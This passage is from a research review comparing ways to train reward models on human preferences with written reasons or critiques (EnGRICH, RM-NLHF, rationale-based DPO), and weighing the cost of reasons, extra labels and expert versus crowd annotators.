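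As in RM-NLHF, only a right choice earns the bonus, but in EnGRICH the bonus rises with the score instead of being all or nothing. EnGRICH also uses the checklist when every assessment of a pair ends in the wrong choice. All of them then earn 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing. EnGRICH therefore shows the model one of its failed critiques with the marked checklist and asks it to try again, without revealing which answer is better. If the new attempt chooses correctly, it replaces the failed one.

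The researchers also keep training the checklist writer. For pairs with human critiques, the goal is to write checklists that rank the reward model's assessments the same way a checklist based on the human critique would. For the other pairs, the goal is to write checklists that give higher scores to assessments that reach the correct choice. After training, the reward model works without any of these helpers.

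Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with other methods on two small models. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Copying critiques (12,000 pairs) | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Labels only (60,000 pairs) | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (12,000 pairs) | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF (60,000 pairs) | 66.3 | 67.2 |
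| EnGRICH (60,000 pairs) | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beat labels-only training by 3.3 points on one model and 2.9 on the other. Its reward model was also more useful for training a chatbot. On a test of following instructions exactly, the chatbot scored 84.8 percent before training, 83.7 after training with the labels-only reward model and 87.1 with EnGRICH's.

In Li and colleagues' tests, RM-NLHF made almost no difference, raising Qwen's score by 0.3 points and lowering Gemma's by 0.2. They had more reason to tune their own method than a rival's, and they used different starting models and fewer pairs than RM-NLHF's developers did. But their test is the closest thing to an independent replication of RM-NLHF, and it suggests that the original gain of about 1.9 points may not be robust.

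### Where EnGRICH's gain comes from

Li and colleagues removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time, using the Gemma model, and their results show that the human critiques were not enough by themselves. Averaging the seven benchmark scores they list for each version gives 70.3 for the full method and 67.4 for labels-only training. The average fell to 66.7 when the checklist writer stopped learning after its initial training on human critiques, and to 67.4 when the checklists applied only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. Earlier work on RM-NLHF had similarly found that bonuses on only part of the data did more harm than good.

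So most of the benefit seems to come from applying what a model learns from the critiques to pairs without them. The critiques still matter, because scores rose steadily as the researchers added them to more of the same 60,000 labelled pairs, going from 0 to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000.

However, each additional human critique also added more input from Qwen3.7-Max, which is far more capable than the models being trained. It wrote the reference checklists and graded the example critiques against them, so some of the improvement could come from its own ability to judge answers. The researchers could have tested this by having it write checklists for the same pairs without the human critiques, but they don't seem to have done so.

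The quality of the critiques is also harder to judge than the benchmark scores. Without the Keypoint-F1 bonus, 26 percent of Gemma's right choices came with a critique that didn't match the human one, compared with 17 percent for the full method. But a model trained to match human critiques should do well on that measure. Stronger evidence is that two other language models improved their answers more when they revised them using EnGRICH's critiques.

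### Why copying might teach less

Training a model to copy annotators' justifications teaches it to predict every word. Perhaps ten words in a 100-word justification identify the decisive fault, so most of the training teaches the model the annotator's phrasing. The model also learns to leave out whatever the annotator left out. The HelpSteer2 annotators wrote their justifications after choosing, but the model has to write its justification before choosing.

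When developers score a model's critique against human reasons, they use the human text as an answer key. The model can use its own words and line of thought, and it isn't rewarded for imitating the human's style.

This explanation is plausible, but comparing HelpSteer2-Preference with RM-NLHF doesn't establish it. HelpSteer2-Preference used a 70-billion-parameter model, 6,766 pairs and RewardBench. RM-NLHF started from smaller models that already reasoned step by step, and used 164,000 pairs and other benchmarks. Any of these differences could explain why reasons helped in one study but not the other.

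The EnGRICH table offers a better test because every method in it starts from the same two models and is tested on the same benchmarks. Copying did worse than labels-only training there, but it also used only a fifth as many pairs. A fairer comparison is with the method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which used the same 12,000 pairs as copying but scored the reasons the model wrote instead of training it to copy reasons. Scoring did better than copying by 4.5 points on Qwen and 1.4 on Gemma.

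That fits the explanation, but scoring wasn't the only difference. The winning method also rewarded right choices by trial and error, which alone might have beaten copying. Training on only the labels for those 12,000 pairs would show whether it does, but Li and colleagues don't report this. Copying also helped in some cases, raising Gemma's score by two points over no training and, in the 2024 study, Llama's from 84.0 to 88.1.

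### Reasons written by machines

A language model can write a reason for every pair in a dataset, which people can rarely afford to do. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) used such reasons to train a chatbot by direct preference optimisation. They added a term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi(r \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$$

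The first part trains the chatbot to favour the chosen answer *y_w* over the rejected one *y_l*. The second trains it to explain that choice, by making the reason *r* more probable when the input states which answer won. The number γ sets the weight of the second part.

The chatbot trained with reasons needed 3,000 pairs to beat its starting version about 60 percent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, while the one trained without reasons needed 9,000. On that dataset, the answers from the chatbot trained with reasons were also less than a fifth as long.

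The chatbot also learned to copy reasons, and this worked. The HelpSteer2 model had to write a reason before it could choose, which put the choice at the end of a long text. The chatbot could choose without writing a reason, and its training on reasons supplemented its training on choices. In the main experiments, the chatbot's starting model had written the reasons, so they were already in a familiar style. These differences support the view that how developers use reasons matters more than whether the model copies them.

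The content of the reasons also mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that each was attached to a different pair, the resulting chatbot won less than 1 percent of comparisons with the one trained on the original reasons. A chatbot trained on reasons that argued for the opposite conclusion won 10 percent. The chatbot learned faster from general reasons, such as "clearer and more concise", than from detailed ones, and Just and colleagues suggest this is because general reasons apply to more pairs. EnGRICH's checklists are based on the opposite assumption. However, a chatbot may also learn a shortcut from general reasons, such as always being brief.

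A reward model can also read machine-written critiques. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024), language models critiqued each answer separately, and a scalar reward model then scored each answer together with its critique. Human-written reasons couldn't easily replace these critiques, because every answer the reward model scores needs a new one, including the many thousands a chatbot produces during training.

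Ye and colleagues estimate that one pair with high-quality critiques is worth about 40 ordinary pairs, because 5,000 pairs with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo gave better results than 200,000 without. With critiques from weaker models, the ratio was between 12 and 18. These figures overstate the benefit of critiques. With only 5,000 pairs, most of the reward models scored below chance on ordinary chat, which left a lot of room for improvement. GPT-4 Turbo also critiqued the test answers, so the reward model could rely on those critiques when judging the same answers.

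The gains also depended on the starting model. Averaged over RewardBench's four categories, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy from 50 to 58 percent for a reward model built on a small Llama model and from 56 to 68 percent for one built on a larger model. For a model already trained on many preferences, they raised accuracy by one point, and critiques from the weakest critic lowered it by eight. A developer with a strong reward model and plenty of labels is therefore likely to gain little from machine-written critiques, at least those of 2024 quality.

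Other developers use no outside reasons. *ConsistRM* (2026) has the reward model write several critiques of the same pair and rewards those that most resemble the rest. This should make its critiques more stable, but if the model usually overlooks the same error, the critiques that overlook it will earn the reward. Human critiques can correct this, provided the people who wrote them noticed the error.

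### Reasons as tags in robot training

Two 2026 studies trained simulated robots on human preferences and the reasons for them. In both, people picked reasons from a short list instead of writing them, so the results apply only loosely to written critiques.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collected 350 comparisons, each between two robot routes to a goal. The annotator chose the better route and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The researchers then added the model's score, with either a low or a high weight, to the robot's ordinary reward for reaching the goal.

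| What the reward model learned from | Success, low weight | Success, high weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Reasons helped at both weights, but regularisation helped more. Regularisation is a standard technique that requires no extra work from annotators. Here it penalises the reward model for giving very large scores or scores that jump from one moment to the next. With regularisation in place, adding reasons raised success by three points at one weight and lowered it by eight at the other. In a blind comparison, three people liked the robots trained with regularisation alone about as much as those trained with regularisation and reasons.

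With only 350 comparisons, a reward model can easily learn accidental features of the examples. Having to predict reasons may help mainly by preventing some of this, in which case a simpler constraint that needs no written reasons would work as well. Just and colleagues' test with shuffled reasons makes this explanation less likely for chatbots, because irrelevant text ruined the training instead of helping a little. Still, researchers who test written reasons should compare them with well-regularised training on labels, not just with the most basic version.

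A reason can also determine how much a choice counts. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of clips from a car-racing game. If one clip was safe but the car drove onto the grass in the other, the safe clip received a label of 1. If both clips were safe and the person preferred one for another reason, such as speed, the preferred clip received 0.75.

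In the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.75 trains the reward model toward a 75 percent chance that the person prefers that clip, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.1. No finite difference is large enough to match a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The reward model therefore learns that leaving the road is worse than being slow, even though the person never compared the two directly.

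After 500 comparisons, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than one trained on preferences alone. It also covered less of the track because it slowed down for bends. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that the faster car would suit a race better, so whether the change is an improvement depends on what the developer wants. The reasons also limited the damage from careless answers. When the researchers randomly changed 60 percent of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car trained with reasons lost much less of its performance than the other car. But it also did badly once more than about 15 percent of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong, because the method relied on those answers most.

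## What does a written reason cost, and would more labels be the better purchase?

Giving a reason can add two seconds or five minutes to a judgement. Even a small improvement in the label justifies a few extra seconds, but the cost of a few extra minutes would buy several more labels from other annotators, which usually improve accuracy too. Extra labels do little to correct mistakes that most annotators share, so a reason is most likely to be worth its cost on judgements where those mistakes occur.

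### Why the measured times differ

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had four people label film reviews as positive or negative, sometimes also highlighting the phrases that justified the label. Kutlu and colleagues timed experienced crowd workers rating web pages with and without an excerpt, and CH-Wang and colleagues timed choices between long answers with and without marked passages. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and then explained their reasoning aloud.

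| Judgement | Kind of reason | Time for the judgement alone | Extra time for the reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this web page relevant? | One pasted excerpt | 27 seconds | 7% |
| Which long answer is better? | Marked passages | 419 seconds | 9% |
| Is this film review positive? | 5 to 11 highlighted phrases | 28 to 104 seconds | 58% to 351% |
| Is this response helpful or harmless? | Spoken explanation | 57 seconds | About 500% |

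Much of the difference comes from how much annotators had to produce. Highlighting each phrase in the film reviews took 10 to 20 seconds, and annotators highlighted several per review. Three of the four annotators took roughly twice as long with highlighting, and the fourth took four and a half times as long. CH-Wang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that spelling out reasons adds little burden, but doubling the time is a lot when annotators could use the extra time to produce a second label.

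The added time also depends on how much of the work the annotator has to do anyway. One person in the film study needed 24 seconds per thousand characters to classify a review and highlight phrases together, but 39 seconds in total to do the two tasks separately. Annotators already find some evidence while reaching a verdict, so only marking it takes extra time. CH-Wang and colleagues explain their 9 percent similarly, since their annotators had to read two long answers carefully before choosing.

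The figure of two extra seconds per excerpt is a best case, because it applies only to workers who had completed at least 20 tasks, 8 percent of the workforce. These workers were much slower at first, and their times fell more gradually when they had to supply excerpts. In a pilot, Kutlu and colleagues paid ten cents for a rating with an excerpt and five cents for one without, then equalised the pay after finding that experienced workers were about as fast at both. A developer who hires many people for a few tasks each can't count on that speed and should expect to pay more than 7 percent extra.

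The spoken explanations took a long time partly because people gave them after judging, so they had to go back over the conversation. The difference is also somewhat smaller than reported, because *PERSONAJUDGE* removes pauses longer than 30 seconds from the judging time but counts the full length of the recordings.

OpenAI's contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of a program, according to McAleese and colleagues. They probably spent most of that time looking for bugs. Someone who only had to choose the better of two programs would need to do much of the same work to choose well, so writing the critique probably adds only a small part of the 50 minutes.

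### What the writing and the checking cost

The average justification in HelpSteer2-Preference is 100 words long, which takes two and a half minutes to type at 40 words a minute. At the same speed, the 10 to 50 words that HelpSteer3-Preference asked for take 15 to 75 seconds. These are minimums, because annotators also have to think about what to write.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) paid people $12 an hour to rate pairs of chatbot answers. Each pair took an average of 79 seconds to read and rate, which comes to about 26 cents per judgement before platform fees. Typing 100 words would add 50 cents at the same wage, roughly the price of two more judgements.

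Other recent prices are similar. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues estimated 10 to 70 cents per preference pair, with annotators spending 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports about 14 pence per crowd label, including fees, for a simpler task. Experts cost far more. *JudgmentBench* values its lawyers' time at an average of $200 an hour.

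More detailed reasons take longer still. Butenko's *Modeling human preference* describes a 2025 project in which annotators compared two answers on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, wrote two or three sentences about each criterion, checked facts and gave sources. Each pair took 10 to 15 minutes, and annotators skipped any that would take more than half an hour. Twelve minutes of annotator time would have been enough for nine ratings in Broukhim and colleagues' study, though its pairs needed no fact-checking.

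Having someone else read the reason also costs money. Kutlu and colleagues hoped that an excerpt would let a reviewer confirm a rating without studying the whole page. Reviewers took 26 seconds, almost exactly as long as rating a page from scratch, although they also had to explain their decision. In *MRMR* (2025), where annotators assessed difficult exam-style questions, each question took 10 minutes to annotate and 4 to validate.

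Chen and colleagues paid five cents for reading an opposing argument and reconsidering, and fifty cents for discussing it, largely because workers in a live conversation spend time waiting for replies. A language model can also read the reasons. Judging by the labelling costs in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, this would cost a quarter of a cent per item on a developer's own computers, or about 36 cents with one of the most expensive commercial models. Even the cheaper model could flag a reason that contradicts the label, though it may miss subtler problems.

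### How good would the label have to be?

Suppose each label is right 70 percent of the time and annotators make their mistakes independently. A majority of three labels is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

So a reason that raises the accuracy of one label from 70 to 78.4 percent is worth buying only if it costs less than two more labels. A more expensive reason would have to raise accuracy by more.

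| A label with a reason costs as much as | To break even, it must be right |
| --- | --- |
| 3 plain labels | 78.4% of the time |
| 5 plain labels | 83.7% of the time |
| 7 plain labels | 87.4% of the time |

At $12 an hour, a typed paragraph falls in the first row. A label with a spoken explanation like those in *PERSONAJUDGE* costs as much as six labels without one. Six votes are no more accurate than five if a coin toss settles ties, so the explained label would have to be right 83.7 percent of the time to match them.

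Most developers buy several labels per pair, which makes reasons look better. If a reason doubles the time, the choice might be between three labels with reasons and six without. Each of the three would need to be right only 74.4 percent of the time to match the six, because a majority vote also improves their accuracy.

For web pages, paying for excerpts worked better than paying for more ratings. Three ratings with excerpts cost 15 cents and gave the right verdict almost 90 percent of the time, more often than five plain ratings, which cost 25 cents. One rating with an excerpt plus one review cost 10 cents and matched the five plain ratings. This is strong evidence for a task where giving a reason takes two seconds, but it doesn't carry over to writing a paragraph about why one story is more moving than another.

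### Mistakes that annotators share

The calculation above overstates the value of extra labels because it assumes that annotators err independently. Suppose instead that one pair in five contains something that misleads every annotator, such as a confidently stated false claim about a medicine. If annotators are right 87.5 percent of the time on the other pairs, a single label is still right 70 percent of the time overall.

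| Number of labels | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, one pair in five fools everybody |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |

Adding more labels cannot raise the last column above 80 percent, but written reasons could if writing them led even a few annotators to check the claim and others then read what those annotators found.

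Drapeau and colleagues found this limit with their questions about where people had lived. After three or four workers, further votes did not improve accuracy. If the workers' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of 23 workers, each right 58 percent of the time, would have been right nearly 80 percent of the time, but the actual majority stayed at 58 percent. At 40 cents a question, the price of eight plain votes, MicroTalk was already right 77 percent of the time, well ahead of plain voting.

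In this experiment, written arguments were a better purchase than more labels on a fixed budget, although Kutlu and colleagues describe it as showing the opposite. But when MicroTalk didn't select workers by the complexity of their explanations, it did only about as well as plain voting at 30 cents a question. The budget also seems to leave out the cost of training and screening workers. The questions were also unusually hard, the kind most likely to fool a majority, and arguments would have little to correct on easy ones.

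### How many annotators make a rating reliable?

Broukhim and colleagues measured how reliability grows with the number of annotators. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two answers, and had 94 people either read the answers or listen to a synthetic voice reading them. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers and not from who did the rating. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor, values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate, and values from 0.75 to 0.9 are good. One person's ratings scored 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. The average of about nine people's ratings scored 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. Reliability for other numbers of annotators follows from a standard formula:

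$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k - 1) R_1}$$

Here *R*₁ is the reliability of one annotator and *R*ₖ is the reliability of the average of *k* annotators. For text, *R*ₖ is 0.49 with three annotators, 0.56 with four and 0.74 with nine. Reliability is poor with one annotator, roughly moderate with three or four, and close to good with nine. Projects that collect three to five judgements per pair, as HelpSteer2-Preference did, would have moderate reliability if their annotators were similar.

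Nine text ratings cost about $2.37 at the study's wage, so good reliability is affordable for a small test set but expensive for a million training pairs. Reliability also means only that a new panel would give similar averages, and the new panel might share the old one's biases. Longer answers got higher ratings in this study, and a larger panel would reproduce that preference more precisely. The text and audio panels preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, although the words were identical. Many of those pairs were close, but the disagreement is still a reason not to assume that a reliable average is correct.

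The study didn't test whether written reasons would reduce the number of annotators needed. It let participants explain their preferences in an optional text box, but didn't compare them with a group that was required to explain.

Instead of buying reasons or relabelling old pairs, a developer can spend the money on labelling new pairs. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used collections of conversations labelled for emotion to predict how a panel would vote. The first extra label on an item improved predictions about three times as much as the second did. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 simulated comparisons, and the advantage was clear in 14. Preference data may behave differently.

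### Reasons as a replacement for other checks

Developers already pay to catch careless annotators, so requiring written reasons could save money, perhaps a lot, if the reasons also catch them. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of the word "they", crowd labels cost $40.98 per 100. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only the labels from workers they judged reliable, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. If requiring a reason had made every label usable, it would have saved money even if it doubled the price of each label.

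Many projects check workers by mixing in test questions with known answers. Experts have to write these questions, they don't suit matters of taste, and Drapeau and colleagues note that scammers have built bots that recognise them. Kutlu and colleagues propose using excerpts instead, because each one can be used to check a worker's answer on a real item. Their workers did well without any test questions, which supports the idea, but Kutlu and colleagues didn't compare the two methods directly.

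Expert audits are a surprisingly weak way to check preference annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and labels the rest at random. On three of four preference datasets, an auditor would have to check 100 to 500 of an annotator's labels to tell reliably whether that person was careful enough, even if the auditor knew how the whole population would split on every pair. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that is a tenth to half of the week's work, so the developer might as well pay the expert to do the labelling.

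But careful people also disagree with each other. Suppose 70 percent of careful people, experts included, prefer the same answer in every pair. An annotator who is careful 95 percent of the time would agree with the expert on 57.6 percent of pairs, and one who is careful 80 percent of the time would agree on 56.4 percent. Telling these two annotators apart, with a 5 percent risk of error either way, would take about 18,000 audited pairs.

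Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest showing annotators some pairs twice. If a careful annotator makes the same choice both times on 95 percent of repeated pairs, the two people in the example would do so on 92.8 and 86 percent. About 220 repeats would be enough to tell them apart without an expert.

Repeats can give the wrong impression of how careful an annotator is. Someone who always picks the longer answer, or always asks the same chatbot, will look careful, while someone with no settled preference will look careless, as many people in PRISM would. A written reason could help with both problems, because an auditor can check a claim such as "the second answer ignores the lower-case instruction" in seconds, without sharing the annotator's taste. Each audited pair should then give the auditor more information, so fewer pairs should be necessary, though nobody seems to have measured how many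 fewer.

These checks can also determine pay. The same paper compares a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the share of items passed. Under either scheme, the developer does worse than if it could observe the annotator's care directly, but checking more items narrows the gap. With four times as many checks, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size under steadily rising pay, but only to slightly less than half under a bonus. This is a mathematical result about an idealised annotator. When Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to real people checking emissions figures, it made no clear difference to their accuracy.

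None of these checks works well when ordinary users choose between two answers in a chatbot, because the developer can't pick their questions or make them choose twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes taking one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer 70 percent of the time, a user who prefers it only half the time is probably clicking at random. That user may instead like the weaker model's style, and a short comment could help the developer tell which.

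### Buying reasons for only some labels

If a reason costs as much as two labels, asking for one on every pair triples the bill, while asking on a fifth of pairs raises it by 40 percent. There is some evidence that a fifth is enough to help train a reward model. EnGRICH had human critiques for only that share of its pairs and still beat training on labels alone. This doesn't show that annotators judge better when they have to explain one choice in five.

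They might, if they didn't know in advance which choices they would have to explain. The form would have to ask for the reason after the annotator had chosen, and let them change their choice while writing the reason. This design is plausible but untested.

Another option is to ask for reasons only when annotators disagree. Drapeau and colleagues considered this for MicroTalk but decided to always have the first worker explain their answer. When five workers all agree, this wastes one explanation. But if the first two workers answer "true", the next two "false" and the fifth "true", having that explanation from the start lets three workers read an opposing argument after a total of ten small tasks, rather than the twelve needed if the system waits for a disagreement. This comparison is theoretical, since they tested only the version they chose.

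Buying reasons only when annotators disagree also misses the mistakes they share. In the earlier example, where every annotator gets the same one pair in five wrong, two annotators would disagree on 17.5 percent of pairs and both be wrong on 21 percent. The developer would buy no reasons for that 21 percent, where they are needed most. Also buying reasons for a small random sample of the pairs on which annotators agree would at least let the developer estimate how common such mistakes are.

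The simplest way to reduce the cost is to ask for shorter reasons. Nobody seems to have compared short and long reasons while keeping everything else the same. One sentence may well be enough to make an annotator reread an answer, though it is less likely to help a second person judge a complicated argument. CH-Wang and colleagues wonder whether annotators could mark only the passages they dislike, or skip the list of reasons for each mark, but leave both ideas for future work.

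Zaidan and colleagues suggest collecting reasons only for the rarer categories, where a model has the fewest examples to learn from. For preferences, a developer could ask for a reason whenever an annotator's choice contradicts an existing reward model. This would spend money on the choices most likely to be mistakes or unusual preferences. But it would also give annotators an incentive to agree with the model to avoid writing, unless they had to explain a random share of their other choices too.

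## When are experts worth their price over crowd workers?

Experts are worth their price when crowd workers tend to make the same mistake, because buying more crowd labels can't correct it. If crowd workers are just careless, collecting several of their labels or writing clearer instructions will usually cost less than hiring experts. And if people disagree about taste, an expert's choice may be no closer to what users want than a crowd worker's.

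Expertise could improve an annotator's work in three ways. A pharmacist comparing two answers about a medicine may choose the better one more often. The pharmacist may also write a more useful critique, for instance by identifying which dose is wrong, and is more likely to notice a mistake in someone else's critique. Most of the evidence is only about choosing the better answer.

### How much better does an expert have to be?

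Wang and colleagues used specialists for HelpSteer3-Preference but don't report their pay. They report only that Scale AI sets rates by project, skill and local living costs, and that active annotators at Translated, which supplied the speakers of other languages, earn at least their local minimum wage. *JudgmentBench* valued its lawyers' time at $200 an hour, nearly 17 times the $12 an hour that Broukhim and colleagues paid crowd workers, though an annotation company might pay lawyers less than that valuation.

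At those rates, one lawyer's label costs about as much as 17 crowd labels, if each label takes the same time. If each crowd worker is right 70 percent of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of 17 is right 96 percent of the time, which few experts could beat. An expert who costs only three times as much as a crowd worker would have to beat a majority vote of three, which is right 78 percent of the time.

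Extra labels can't correct mistakes the whole crowd shares. If every crowd worker gets the same one pair in five wrong, their majority vote can be right at most 80 percent of the time, however many workers vote, so an expert who is right 85 percent of the time would do better.

### Coffee and Floga

In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), crowd workers overlooked errors that took no special knowledge to spot. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in 12 ways, which varied in length, factual errors and quality of English. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute-playing. On Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers judged 5,280 comparisons between these answers, and 20 "experts" judged a sample of 200. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings.

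| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Based on crowd workers' ratings, a long correct answer would beat a long answer with several major errors only 59 percent of the time, counting ties as half a win. With experts' ratings, the figure is 83 percent. Crowd workers even rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones.

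Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but this didn't help the crowd workers, who rated short answers with several major errors (955) about as highly on accuracy as short correct ones (963). The experts were much better at spotting factual errors, but on helpfulness they strongly favoured length, rating long correct answers at 1208 and short ones at 979, compared with the crowd's 1045 and 983.

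That wider gap could appear even if the experts were no more biased, because people who click carelessly show all their preferences more weakly, including any preference for length. When Wu and Aji looked at how often each group chose the longer answer, the experts showed the least bias. Their definition of helpfulness also included depth, which is easier to achieve in 100 words than in 50.

Wu and Aji headed one part of their paper "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", but their experts were people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not specialists in the questions' subjects. These experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, while crowd workers could submit an answer after 20 seconds, so the study may have measured care more than knowledge. A subtle mistake about a medicine would test knowledge better than Floga did. The experts' exact ratings are also uncertain,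 because some kinds of answer appeared in only 28 of their comparisons.

### Both groups on the same pairs

MultiPref, one of the datasets in which Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement, allows a fairer comparison because two ordinary crowd workers and two experts labeled every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as having a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups.

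The two experts agreed on 49.9 percent of the 10,461 pairs. Jha doesn't report how often the crowd workers agreed overall, but the other numbers imply that they agreed on 55 percent of the pairs where the experts agreed. The crowd workers probably agreed less often on the pairs that divided the experts, so their overall rate was probably below 55 percent. We can't tell from this which group was more consistent.

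Jha then looked at the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The groups gave different labels to 23.6 percent of these pairs and chose opposite winners in 9.2 percent. Across the whole dataset, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 percent, depending on the rule for settling a split between two annotators.

MultiPref has no answer key, so these figures don't show which group was right. The differences also may not come from expertise. Jha made the same comparison between the researchers who built MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and the experts they recruited. They gave different labels in 30.5 percent of 246 cases and chose opposite winners in 8.5 percent. These two well-qualified groups therefore differed about as much as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did. The two datasets have different questions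 and answers, but any two small groups may well differ this much.

For some purposes, the choice between experts and crowd workers hardly matters. Jha ranked six models by each group's labels and got the same order. With ten models, Jha estimates an 86 percent chance that switching groups would change the order, because the models' scores would be closer together. Disagreements between the groups may matter more for training a reward model, which uses every label individually, but Jha didn't test this.

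Three AI judges also agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowd workers' preferences, but couldn't test this. Some crowd workers may also have asked a chatbot for answers. If either explanation is right, crowd labels would add less to what a developer can already get from a model.

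### Specialists for science, code and languages

Three of the four subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference had stricter entry requirements for annotators. In all four, annotators justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on each subset and tested it on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

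| Subset | Extra requirement | Pairs | Weighted kappa after filtering | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | None | 18,638 | 0.896 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 0.894 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code | Work in software engineering | 8,857 | 0.897 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Languages other than English | Fluency | 8,063 | 0.857 | 82.4 | 69.4 |

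The kappas can't show whether specialists agree more, because Wang and colleagues calculated them after the same kind of filtering as in HelpSteer2-Preference. Suppose three specialists and three generalists judge the same pairs, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three annotators in a group agree. If the annotators err independently, specialists who are each right 90 percent of the time will all agree on 73 percent of pairs, and generalists who are each right 70 percent of the time will all agree on 37 percent. Both groups will have a kappa of 1 on the pairs that remain, so the difference in agreement will be visible only in how many pairs the developer discarded.

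The real filter was less strict but had the same effect. A fair comparison would have both groups judge the same pairs and use either their raw kappas or the share of each group's pairs that the filter removed. Wang and colleagues list neither beside the filtered kappas.

The reward models' scores are more informative, but they don't clearly favour specialists. Fewer than 5,000 science pairs were about as useful as almost 19,000 general ones, which could mean that a specialist's label is worth several ordinary ones. It could also mean that more labels of the same kind add little beyond a few thousand pairs, because the roughly 7,000 usable pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, which didn't require specialists, gave a similar RM-Bench score of 77.3. The best RM-Bench score came from the language subset, which had the lowest kappa.

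The model trained on the software engineers' labels scored lowest on RM-Bench. In JudgeBench's small coding section, it was right 55 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the model trained on general labels. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the engineers' guidelines covered comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks test only correctness. If so, the engineers may have judged well by a standard the benchmarks don't measure.

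HelpSteer3-Preference also leaves out some of the prompts where expertise could matter most, because its guidelines required annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice.

### Attention and instructions

When crowd labels are poor because workers aren't paying attention, more attentive annotators may fix the problem, whether or not they are specialists. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was an example of negative campaigning. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled 100 texts from each study. They gave the same written rules to 13 language models and 165 crowd workers, and each worker labelled 20 texts from one study.

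The crowd workers agreed with the students less than the recent models did, on both the clearer and the less clear tasks. The students' labels can't be assumed correct, since the students had no training for these tasks and often disagreed with each other. Their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 on the seven clearer tasks and 0.28 on the rest.

Scholars with relevant expertise labelled some of the texts from two of the studies. Nakamura and colleagues found no sign that the scholars disagreed with the students more than the students disagreed with each other.

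On one task, agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 after the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases to the instructions. The students had written the new rules themselves and were labelling the same texts a second time, which probably helped. But most of the recent models, which had neither advantage, also moved closer to the students' labels. A developer should therefore try better instructions before paying for experts, although rules for judging which of two answers is better are harder to write than rules for deciding whether a text mentions taxes.

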